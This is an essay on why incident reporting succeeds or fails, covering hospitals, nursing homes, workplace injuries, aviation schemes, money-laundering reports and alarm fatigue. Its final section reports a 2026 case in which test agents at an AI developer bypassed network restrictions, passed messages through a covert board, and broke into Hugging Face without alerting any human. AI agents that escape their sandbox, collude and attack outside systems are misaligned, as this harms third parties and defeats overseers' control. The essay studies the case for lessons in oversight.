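In July 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) published an update, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, based on Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals answered questions about 266 harmful events. They had missed 49% and captured 35%, and the status of the other 16% was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

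The fall in missed events from 86% to 49% may be an improvement, as news reports presented it, but the two studies measured different things. The newer study counted an event as captured if any of the hospital's surveillance systems had found it, whereas the older one looked at incident reports. Hospitals had found 54% of the captured events through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. The figures show that hospitals now know about more of the harm they cause, but not that staff have become more willing to report it.

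The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not tell another 20% apart from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Hospitals said their systems should have caught the event in only 8% of cases. Definitions also varied, so the same injury could be reportable in one hospital and not in another. The inspector general recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions, similar to its 2012 request for a list of reportable events.

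### When the law requires a report

HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) traced the events in the 2008 sample that state laws required hospitals to report. About half the states had reporting systems, and most of these covered only a short list of serious events, so only 12% of the harm nationally was reportable. The sample contained 35 reportable events, and hospitals reported 3 of them.

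The state required hospitals to report these events, but most went unreported because staff had not told the hospital about them, rather than because the hospital hid them. Hospitals had recorded only four of the 35 events in their own reporting systems, and they reported three of those to the state. The other 31 were in neither system.

The same numbers allow a rough test of whether a state duty changes what staff report internally. Hospitals had captured 4 of the 35 events that the state required them to report (11%) and 36 of the other 258 (14%). The first group is too small for the difference to mean anything, but there is no sign that the legal duty affected internal reporting. A broader duty didn't help much either. Pennsylvania required hospitals to report harm of any severity, and it received reports of 3 of its 21 reportable events. The other states received no reports of their 14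 reportable events.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) shows a different pattern among the 94 events in the 2018 sample that hospitals had already captured. Hospitals had to report 15 of these events to a state or to a federal infection-tracking system, and reported 5 (33%). Reporting the other 79 was voluntary, and hospitals reported 7 (9%). If the events were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance alone about one time in fifty.

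This is some of the little direct evidence that a duty to report makes a difference, but it is weak. The 94 events happened to 61 patients, so they were not fully independent, and the compulsory reports concerned different kinds of harm from the voluntary ones. The voluntary figure leaves out reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse errors for hospitals in confidence, because the law protects that information. Hospitals answered the survey about five years after the events, and the inspectors counted "don't know" as no report.

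Even at the higher figure, hospitals failed to report two-thirds of the events they knew about and had to report. Some misapplied the rule. Even a precise trigger requires staff to work out dates correctly, and one hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, though the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

### Falls in nursing homes

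The largest recent test of a reporting duty comes from nursing homes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services requires homes to record any fall with a major injury, such as a broken bone, in a standard assessment of the resident. When a resident goes into hospital, the home has 14 days to complete an assessment. The hospital also bills Medicare, which creates an independent record of the injury. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) matched the two sets of records for the year to June 2023. Hospital bills showed 42,236 such falls. Homes left out 18,369 of them and so reported 57%.

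The share of falls that homes did not report ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, under the same federal rule. Homes did not report 54% of falls among residents who had stayed 100 days or less, and half that share among longer-term residents. The inspectors did not establish why. Some homes may not have learned how serious the injury was until after the resident had left, although CMS expects them to correct the assessment when they find out.

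Homes also have a motive to leave falls out, because CMS publishes each home's fall rate to help families choose. Homes with the lowest published rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that the inspectors found, compared with about a third at homes with the highest rates. Part of this difference arises because leaving falls out lowers a home's published rate, but a low rate can still mislead families who use the website. One New York home with the top overall rating had 13 serious falls and reported 3.

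The problem extends to home health agencies, which treat patients in their own homes. HHS OIG found in 2023 that these agencies had not accurately reported 55% of major-injury falls, a finding it repeated in a presentation about the study (HHS OIG, 2026).

The legal duty may not fully explain the higher capture rate of 57%, compared with 14%. The kind of event seems to matter at least as much as the kind of duty. A fall that puts someone in hospital is among the most conspicuous kinds of patient harm, and staff in the 2008 hospital sample had reported nearly every fall, although no federal rule named falls. How the report is used may also matter at least as much, because a nurse's internal report did not lower a published score.

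CMS plans to add hospital bills to its measure of falls, to count some of the injuries that nursing homes leave out. This would encourage reporting more than another reminder that it is mandatory, because leaving out a fall would no longer reliably improve a home's score.

### Injuries at work

Employers in many countries must by law record or report injuries, and here too independent counts are higher than reported ones. British employers must report deaths, listed injuries, and injuries that keep an employee from normal work for more than seven days. In the year to March 2025 they reported about 59,000 non-fatal injuries to employees. An estimated 680,000 workers were injured, based on the Labour Force Survey of a sample of households.

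Dividing one number by the other gives a capture rate of about 9%, which is misleading because most of the injuries people mention in the survey are too minor for the law to cover. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates that employers report about half of reportable injuries. Any capture rate depends on which events go into the total, and including minor injuries here makes the same system look about five times worse.

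In the United States, the official injury statistics come from a survey of employers, who answer from logs they must keep. Rosenman and colleagues compared the survey with other records in Michigan, including workers' compensation claims, and estimated in 2006 that it missed as many as 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Some of the missing cases involved no breach of duty, because the survey excludes some groups, such as the self-employed.

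Until 2015, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, required employers to report promptly only deaths and incidents that put three or more workers in hospital. It then required them to report every amputation, loss of an eye and hospital admission within 24 hours. Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, including thousands that the regulator would otherwise seldom have heard about. Based on compensation claims in several states, the regulator thought that perhaps half or more of severe injuries were still going unreported. Nobody ran a well-publicised voluntary scheme alongside the new duty, so we can't tell how much of the increase required compulsion.

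### The argument in medicine

Doctors and safety experts have argued about compulsory reporting since the Institute of Medicine proposed separate mandatory and voluntary systems in 2000. The Institute defended the mandatory system mainly on grounds of accountability. It argued that the public was entitled to know that someone would investigate the worst harm, and that the prospect of exposure would give hospitals a reason to spend money on safety.

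Michael Cohen, a pharmacist who led the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, replied in the *British Medical Journal* that error reporting should be voluntary because voluntary systems give better information for preventing errors. A practitioner who chooses to report wants to explain what went wrong, including details such as a confusing label or an interrupted handover, while someone who reports under threat tends to give only what the form requires and protect themselves. Cohen's organisation ran a voluntary scheme for medication errors, so he knew the subject but also had an interest in defending such schemes.

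Low capture rates are a problem for both sides. In 2008, at least, hospitals reported so few of the events on state lists that the states could hardly hold them to account for serious harm. Voluntary reporting did no better at finding harm, and it missed deaths. But Cohen's claim was mainly about what a report contains, which a capture rate does not measure. Fifty candid accounts of a drug mix-up may be enough to get a label redesigned, even if a thousand more went unreported. Accountability needs something closer to a full count, because a hospital that reports only half its deaths can choose which ones to leave out. Both sides could therefore be right about the system they cared about, which was roughly the Institute's reason for proposing two.

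### What the comparisons cannot show

Set side by side, the studies seem to favour compulsion.

| Events | Who checked, and how | Duty to report | Capture rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm in three US hospitals, 2004 | Classen and colleagues, chart review and diagnosis codes | Voluntary | 1% (4 of 393) |
| Harm in a Swedish hospital, 2009–2012 | Rutberg and colleagues, chart review | Voluntary | 6% (17 of 271) |
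| Harm to US Medicare patients, 2008 | HHS OIG, chart review | Broad instructions, usually no list | 14% (40 of 293) |
| The part of that harm on state lists | HHS OIG, chart review | Hospital must report to the state | 9% (3 of 35) |
| Serious nursing-home falls, 2022–2023 | HHS OIG, hospital bills | Home must report to CMS | 57% (23,867 of 42,236) |
| Reportable injuries to British employees | Health and Safety Executive, household survey | Employer must report to the state | About half |

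The table does not support that conclusion. Its voluntary rows cover every kind of harm, including infections and side effects that staff may not recognise, while the two high figures are for injuries that are hard to overlook. The one mandatory row that covers a wide range of medical harm is as low as the voluntary ones. Legislators tend to require reporting of events that are easy to identify, which would give mandatory systems higher capture rates even if the duty to report had no effect.

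The state and federal rules bind the hospital, the home or the employer, whereas a nurse decides whether to file an internal report. A low figure in the fourth row may therefore be due to nurses having no duty to report.

A better study would impose a duty to report on randomly chosen hospitals, and have reviewers check charts for the same kinds of event in those hospitals and the others, before and after the duty began. They would need to read a great many charts because the most serious events are rare. Almost nobody has tried anything like this. Regulators usually impose a duty on everyone at once, often after a scandal that itself makes people more willing to report.

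### Whether reporting makes care safer

Reporting every incident would achieve little if the reports led to no changes. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies published from 1999 to early 2014. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors and gave no strong evidence that it performed better. The other 35 examined its effects. Some described local fixes, such as a change to a ward's procedures, but there was little evidence that reporting reduced harm to patients or led managers to deal with the underlying causes of error.

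Most reported events in American hospitals did not lead to changes. In the 2008 sample, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed a policy after 5. Fewer than 2% of all the harmful events that reviewers had found led to a new policy. Ten years later, hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 events captured by reporting systems for which inspectors had enough information, and 11 of these led to improvements such as extra training. At the Swedish hospital, the rate of harm did not change significantly over four years, despite thousands of reports a year and several safety campaigns.

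Reporting also takes a lot of staff time. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that filling in incident forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees of Britain's National Health Service. When the commentary *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* appeared in 2018, England's national system had collected over 4 million reports, compared with about 1.25 million in NASA's aviation scheme, which had been running since 1976. The commentary found a lack of evidence that care had become safer. A system that receives hundreds of thousands of reports every six months cannot study most of them closely.

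Reporting may still be useful, since few of the studies could have detected a modest benefit. In a study that measures harm by counting reports, more candid reporting may also look like a decline in safety. Stavropoulou and colleagues thought that systems could work better if they had explicit criteria for what counts as an incident and if clinical teams ran them instead of a central department. The first suggestion supports listing the incidents that count, although an organisation could do this without making any report compulsory.

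These studies also deal almost entirely with reports made for learning, and do not measure whether anyone called for help at the time. Several of the patients whose cases never reached a state system had received life-sustaining treatment, so staff had noticed the problem and acted on it. If a nurse calls a doctor to a bleeding patient but files no incident form, the case counts in this research as a failure to report.

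## How penalties, protection and volume change what people report

Even when reporting is mandatory, workers have a reason to hide their mistakes if the company disciplines those who report and rarely finds out about those who keep quiet. They have a reason to report if the company instead forgives the mistake and fines people for hiding it. Even then, the company might learn little if it demands so many reports that nobody reads them.

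### Denmark's 2001 law

Until 2001, Danish pilots could report safety problems to the country's aviation authority, but nothing protected them from prosecution or kept their reports from the press. In 1997 the authority had to disclose the contents of reports under freedom of information law. Aircraft operators objected, and by 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 level, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

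According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), Danish air traffic controllers also avoided reporting some losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared punishment for events they had partly caused. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took it up.

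Parliament changed the law unanimously, and the new system began in August 2001. Pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and certified airports now had to report listed events or risk a fine. In return, nobody could prosecute or discipline them on the basis of a report that arrived within 72 hours. This immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching the confidentiality of a report also became an offence.

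Pilots and controllers often see each other's mistakes, and the law required both to report them. A controller whose error a pilot had reported was protected from penalty only if the controller reported it too. As a side effect, the law made honest reporting less risky and silence riskier, partly because someone else was likely to report the error.

Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). This 65-fold increase overstates the change in reporting of serious events, because the new reports included many small deviations and technical faults. Reports of losses of separation rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The share of all such losses that were reported is unknown, because nobody had an independent count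 of them.

Danish pilots already had a voluntary scheme, but their reports rose by more than 75% under the mandatory one, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), Denmark's paper for an international conference. The increase lasted. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic control, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

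Nobody can say how much of this came from the duty and how much from the protection, because both began on the same day. At about that time, Naviair also briefed its controllers at length, let them report electronically, and set up a department with six investigators who told reporters what they had concluded. The fall in reports after 1997 is some evidence that confidentiality matters by itself, since reporting was voluntary both before and after the disclosure. Denmark has no similar test of the duty, because it never tried compulsory reporting without protection. Such a rule would probably have produced few reports of errors that nobody else had noticed, because a controller would have faced likely punishment for reporting and only a small chance of a fine for staying silent.

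The reports seem to have made one kind of flying safer. Analysts noticed many cases of aircraft nearly entering a runway without permission, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign to address the problem. Recorded runway incursions by private pilots fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Pilots may instead have become less willing to report incursions, but this is less likely because the overall number of reports stayed steady.

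### A voluntary scheme with limited immunity

The United States protects people who report aviation incidents but does not require them to report. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) followed the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

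The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, then decided that NASA should run it. The FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, so pilots had good reason not to confess to the agency. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports. The FAA may not use the reports as evidence against anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

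The pilot also gets something in return for reporting. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), someone who has broken an aviation rule will not be fined or lose their licence for a time if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found them to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
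- They sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still learn of the violation from another source and record a finding. NASA time-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and sends it back, so the pilot has proof of reporting.

This waiver is most valuable to pilots who suspect that a controller saw their mistake. Pilots whose mistakes went unseen have little to gain from it, so they have to care enough about safety to fill in the form. Denmark added a fine for not reporting, which gives these pilots at least some selfish reason to report.

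| | Denmark from 2001 | American ASRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report | Yes, for listed events | None |
| Deadline for protection | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Protection | No prosecution or discipline based on the report | No fine or licence suspension, though the FAA may still find a violation |
| Main exclusions | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, incompetence, a violation in the previous five years |

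The American scheme shows that people will report in large numbers without being required to. It received about 400 reports a month at first and an average of 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) records that by April 2026 the monthly figure generally exceeded 10,000 and the total had passed 2.3 million.

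SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat these reports as statistically valid data, although they cannot show how common a problem is. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, while mechanics sent 260. That difference may reflect who knows the scheme and who benefits from the waiver more than where the dangers are. Controllers sent only 266, but they have a separate programme with its own rules.

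Most reports also get little attention after the first reading. Two analysts screen each one within five working days, but fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. In February 2026 NASA issued 36 safety alerts, about one for every 250 reports it received. NASA can't correct a hazard itself, so it has to persuade the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer to do so. The scheme suits learning much better than urgent response, for which five days is far too long.

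### Where just culture draws the line

Aviation safety specialists call the principle behind such protections *just culture*. The psychologist James Reason described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to provide safety information and know where the line is drawn between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It replaced the "no-blame culture" popular in the 1990s, which Reason thought had failed to deal with people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things.

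The Global Aviation Information Network describes four kinds of conduct, taken from work by Marx. Human error is an inadvertent slip. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Recklessness is knowingly taking an obvious and unjustified risk, and an intentional violation is going ahead with an act while knowing or foreseeing the result. The network favours a disciplinary policy under which employers punish recklessness and intentional violations but not error or ordinary negligence. Reason reported that organisations that had tried to separate culpable acts from blameless ones judged only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable.

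Reason proposed a "substitution test" for doubtful cases. Colleagues ask whether another person with the same motivation, skill and qualifications could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the person who made it is probably blameless. If someone deliberately broke a rule, investigators also ask whether the rule was workable and whether breaking it had become normal practice.

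The officer of the deck on USS Fitzgerald is a difficult case for the just-culture approach. The officer knowingly broke a clear and workable order, which looks reckless. But breaches of the captain's standing orders were almost routine on the ship, so another officer might well have done the same. A just-culture panel could reasonably have found the officer reckless or not. It would at least have asked the same question about officers who failed to call the captain on uneventful nights.

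The line is hardest to apply when an employee is deciding whether to report. They may not know whether a panel will call their conduct negligent or reckless, and hearing that 90% of cases are blameless won't comfort someone who fears being in the other 10%. The consequences of a report can also feel like punishment even when nobody intends them to. Naviair's investigators could give management a controller's name if the report suggested diminished competence, and the employer could then require retraining or withdraw the controller's certificate. SKYbrary stresses that such steps never have a disciplinary purpose, but that may matter little to a controller who has lost the job.

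Neither the Danish nor the American scheme fully follows its own principle of just culture, which is to judge people by their conduct rather than the outcome. Both withdraw protection if the event was an accident, so the same slip is protected if two aircraft narrowly miss each other but not if they collide. A practical defence is that accidents are hard to hide and are investigated separately, whereas near misses are easier to conceal, so reporting them depends more on protection.

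### When fines produce too many reports

Penalties for not reporting can fail in the opposite way, by producing reports that nobody can use. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how this can happen under laws that require banks to report suspected money laundering.

Governments cannot watch every transaction, so they rely on banks to report suspicious ones and use those reports to choose which to investigate. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but loses only the cost of filing if it reports an innocent one. A larger fine therefore makes the bank report weaker suspicions too. Investigators receive these mixed in with the strong ones, so they learn less from each report.

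An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose 100,000 transactions look at least slightly odd. Of these, 1,000 have a 50% chance of being money laundering, 9,000 have a 5% chance and 90,000 have a 0.5% chance, which makes 1,400 real cases. Filing a report costs the bank $100, and investigators can examine 1,000 transactions. They pick reports at random because the reports look alike. If there are no reports, they pick from all the transactions. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government discovers a missed case.

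| Expected fine for a missed case | The bank reports when its suspicion is above | Number of reports | Cases that investigators find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Never reports | 0 | 14 |
| $1,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 500 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 95 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 14 |

The first fine is very useful to investigators. A fine ten times as large gives them only a fifth of that benefit, and one a hundred times as large leaves them no better off than if banks had reported nothing.

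The result holds only if investigators cannot tell strong reports from weak ones. If banks honestly ranked their suspicions, investigators could start at the top and find 500 cases regardless of the fine. But a bank that fears a fine has little reason to label a report as weak, because the report might later prove important. Another solution is to charge for reports, and in the example a charge of $900 each would restore the 10% threshold under the $10,000 fine. Banks might tolerate this, but charging a nurse or a pilot to report a hazard would be absurd.

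US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Among the banks that tracked follow-up, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The institute wanted lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share that proved useful may be higher. Takáts also compared the model with real data and, in the 2006 draft, described the evidence as consistent with the model's predictions.

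*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), however, compared Italian banks' reporting before and after the authorities inspected them, and found that inspections led banks to file more reports. The effect was stronger when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The model could still be right, because a larger fine can make a bank report weaker suspicions without looking any harder, while an inspector can find that its monitoring is poor and make it improve. Pressing banks to detect more may therefore be safer than pressing them to file more reports.

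False alarms also limit the case for penalising every unreported incident. In the earlier decision model, each false alarm did a fixed amount of harm. But when the people who read reports are already busy, each false alarm delays their reading of a genuine report, so the organisation should want its staff to be more selective.

A list of definite events limits the number of reports to the number of events, whereas a nervous bank can find any number of transactions suspicious. But a list keeps the volume low only if the events on it are rare. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a purely factual trigger, and they and other institutions filed about 21 million of those reports in the same fiscal year.

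### When people certify what they have not done

Volume can make the people who write reports dishonest, as well as overwhelm those who read them. Wong and Gerras, both former US Army officers, described this happening in the Army in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015). They cite a 2002 study which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory tasks in the Army's cycle of preparing units for deployment.

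Commanders could rarely admit that they had not complied, so many reported that they had. One captain told Wong and Gerras that a nine-man squad would choose its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name. Another said that quarterly training on sexual assault consisted of gathering the platoons around their radios and telling them not to touch girls. A third had reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone tried to move them.

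Officers who received such reports often knew they were unreliable because they had written similar ones themselves. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". They think officers stop seeing a false signature as a moral choice after signing enough forms that nobody seems to use. The evidence comes from discussions with scores of officers, mostly captains and above, so it cannot show how common the practice is. But the arithmetic alone means some reports of full compliance must have been false.

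Most of these examples concern routine certificates, but one is closer to incident reporting. In Iraq and Afghanistan, junior leaders had to prepare a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account with pictures, for events such as contact with the enemy. A senior officer said people left enemy contacts unreported because they thought the storyboards were useless and wanted to avoid the work. A captain who did report said he had already given the facts by radio and in a written debrief, and eventually began pasting new incidents into old storyboards.

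The demand for a fuller account had therefore discouraged people from giving the first notice, which was the part a commander needed urgently. Rules that ask for a short call first and a document later avoid some of this problem, but only if the document is worth writing. Someone who knows a two-minute call will lead to four hours of paperwork may not call.

A false report is more dangerous than a missing one because it makes the record look complete, whereas a superior might notice a gap. If an organisation punishes people for missing reports but never checks the contents of the ones they file, filing a false report becomes the safest choice for an overworked employee.

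### Alarm fatigue and missed patterns

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Machines can cause it as easily as anxious colleagues can. The problem came up after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people.

The airport's controllers had a system that used a sound and a flashing label to warn of possible collisions. Homendy (2026), the NTSB chair, testified in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the warning was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the half-hour before the collision. Researchers have estimated that 81% to 87% of such warnings are nuisances. The system also presented every conflict the same way, so controllers had to work out which ones were urgent.

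Alarm fatigue does not explain the accident by itself. Within seconds of the last warning, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. The crew missed most of that instruction because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button. The NTSB still recommended warnings that show how severe a conflict is. Severity ratings would help with human reports too, because an urgent label is useless if every report has one.

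The FAA also had years of data on close encounters near the airport. Radar and other flight data showed 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a helicopter on one of two local routes came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane, and 348 when they came within 500 feet. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that, according to NTSB staff, the FAA had mostly reviewed such events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule.

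Few of those encounters would have justified waking a senior official, but together they were a strong warning about the route. Fewer reports would have made the pattern harder to see, so this failure was different from one in which repeated false alarms lead people to ignore real ones. The FAA needed someone to count the reports and the authority to close the route when the count was too high.

Fear had also reduced reporting. The same NTSB staff said that FAA employees feared retaliation, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Confidential reporting to NASA had existed for half a century, but people inside the regulator still did not feel safe reporting to their own managers.

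### Designing duties and channels

Controlled research offers little help in choosing between these arrangements. *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, a 2012 systematic review by Parmelli and colleagues published by Cochrane, found only four studies that met its standards. One compared sites with and without a new reporting system, before and after it began, and found a significant increase in reports. The other three followed reporting rates over time, and only one of them found a significant increase. The reviewers concluded that the studies were too limited to guide practice.

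Designers therefore have to rely on cases like those above, which support some measures much better than others. A duty to report urgently should cover a few rare events that people can recognise without judging their importance. Penalising silence does the least damage for such events, because it cannot produce more reports than there are events. Large fines for failing to report anything "suspicious" or "concerning" invite the over-reporting in Takáts's model. Limiting the total number of reporting requirements also makes sense, for example by requiring managers to remove an old one before they add a new one. Wong and Gerras similarly wanted the most senior leaders to accept some political risk in cutting requirements, and leaders at other levels to be satisfied when units report only 85% compliance in some areas.

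Organisations need a protected channel for near misses, run by people who have no power to punish the reporter. Denmark and the United States both separated the people who read reports from those who impose penalties, and both received large numbers of reports, though only Denmark made reporting a duty. This suggests that protection matters more than compulsion for near misses, but two national schemes that differ in many other ways cannot prove it. Neither scheme offered unconditional immunity, so neither is evidence for it. The people running a protected channel must also be able to pass on urgent information, as NASA's can.

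Audits against independent records would help with almost every failure described here. The FAA could have compared the radar record of close encounters with the reports that pilots and controllers filed each month, to see how much people were leaving out and where the encounters were concentrated. An auditor could also have asked a few members of that nine-man squad what they had learned on the online course. Counting reports and rewarding the units that send the most is a poor substitute, because people can meet a quota with trivial reports.

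Reporters should also get an answer. The Global Aviation Information Network thought that a reporting system would die out if its users never saw any benefit. This is plausible, given how many employees keep quiet because they expect nothing to change, but nobody has tested it in the Danish or American schemes. Naviair's investigators knew the reporter's name but kept it confidential, so they could write back when they received a report and again when they had finished with it. NASA can't do this once it has removed the name. Instead, it publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter, and pilots can find out what happened to their own report only if it appears there.

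## How AI developers handled early warnings of serious incidents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible about a week after the break-in ended. In May, an internal team had seen models breaking the rules of their tests, and in June, on-call staff had looked into an alert. The case shows in unusual detail how a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, handled warnings internally.

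Nearly everything the public knows about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. But Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the groups' agreement with OpenAI covered only what the models did and why, not whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated.

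### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI was running the models as *agents*, which use software tools over many steps to complete a task. In many of the tests, OpenAI did not allow the agents to use the internet or contact one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a shorter account OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

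| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity. On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. Staff opened a security incident, found signs of an intruder with administrator access, and rebuilt the service |
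| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then to connect them with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In its shorter account, it says they "should have" and admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

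### Where the warnings stopped

Detection, one of the five steps from event to action, worked fairly well at first. People or machines noticed something wrong in May, in June and again in early July. Detection failed when it mattered most, after agents regained internet access on 8 July. Nobody at OpenAI noticed until the alert on 19 July. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

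The team that gave the May warning may not have recognised what it saw as a serious incident. OpenAI has since said it used to treat *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, largely as a research question. A researcher who thought this way might reasonably see an agent get around a restriction and save the finding for a paper. It is not known whether the May team did think this way. OpenAI has also not said whom the team told, so the problem could equally have been the team's report, or someone who received it and did not pass it on.

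The relay failure in July is a much clearer case. On 27 June, the on-call staff worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into the wider network. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage of that service did not know about the message board, although at least two groups of employees had found it by then. Staff accidentally wiped the message board when they rebuilt the service, and the leaders had no reason to watch for a new one, which agents had set up by 8 July.

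The company failed to act properly twice, when its on-call staff let the test continue in June and when it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The restart was more defensible, because staff had by then blocked the weaknesses they knew about and removed the exposed passwords. But they had treated the problem as a software fault. If the leaders had known what happened in May and June, they might have asked what the agents were trying to do with that fault.

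### What a factual trigger would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had already had a rule that anyone who learns that a model under test has reached the internet without permission must tell the head of security within an hour. The May team would have had to report what it saw, however minor or interesting it seemed, and the head of security would have known nearly six weeks before the outage. The report alone might not have led anyone to stop testing in May, since the agents had done no known damage. It would have been most useful on 5 July, when the leaders would have known from it that the incident was not the first.

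The same rule might not have covered the alert of 27 June. The security tool had flagged scanning inside OpenAI's own research network, and OpenAI did not mention the internet when it described what the staff found. A second trigger, for agents in separate tests communicating with one another, would have applied, because the staff had established that this was happening. But the agents' use of a message board took OpenAI by surprise, and someone drafting the list in the spring would have been much more likely to think of internet access. The usual weakness of lists is that they omit what their drafters did not foresee. A third trigger, based on the American nuclear rule on plant behaviour "that is not understood", could cover a model that uses a tool in a way the test's designers did not plan.

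A reporting duty for staff could not have helped between 8 and 19 July, because no human at OpenAI knew the attack was happening and the only witnesses inside the company were the agents. Some agents declined to take part, and OpenAI has published reasoning in which agents described the attack as unethical. But Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, noted in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that none of the agents alerted a human.

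A developer could try to train its models to report such things. OpenAI's announced training is a partial step towards this. It rewards a model for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible, and it aims to make models more honest about their own actions. Neither is the same as training a model to tell a person what other agents are doing.

### The decision to continue

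The alert of 27 June counts against the view that OpenAI's main problem was the lack of a duty to report. The tool raised the alarm, and the right people received it and understood the situation fairly well, but they advised that the test could go on. Casar's letter similarly complains that OpenAI's systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that the company let testing continue both times. If the problem was how people responded to accurate reports, a duty to make more of them would have changed little.

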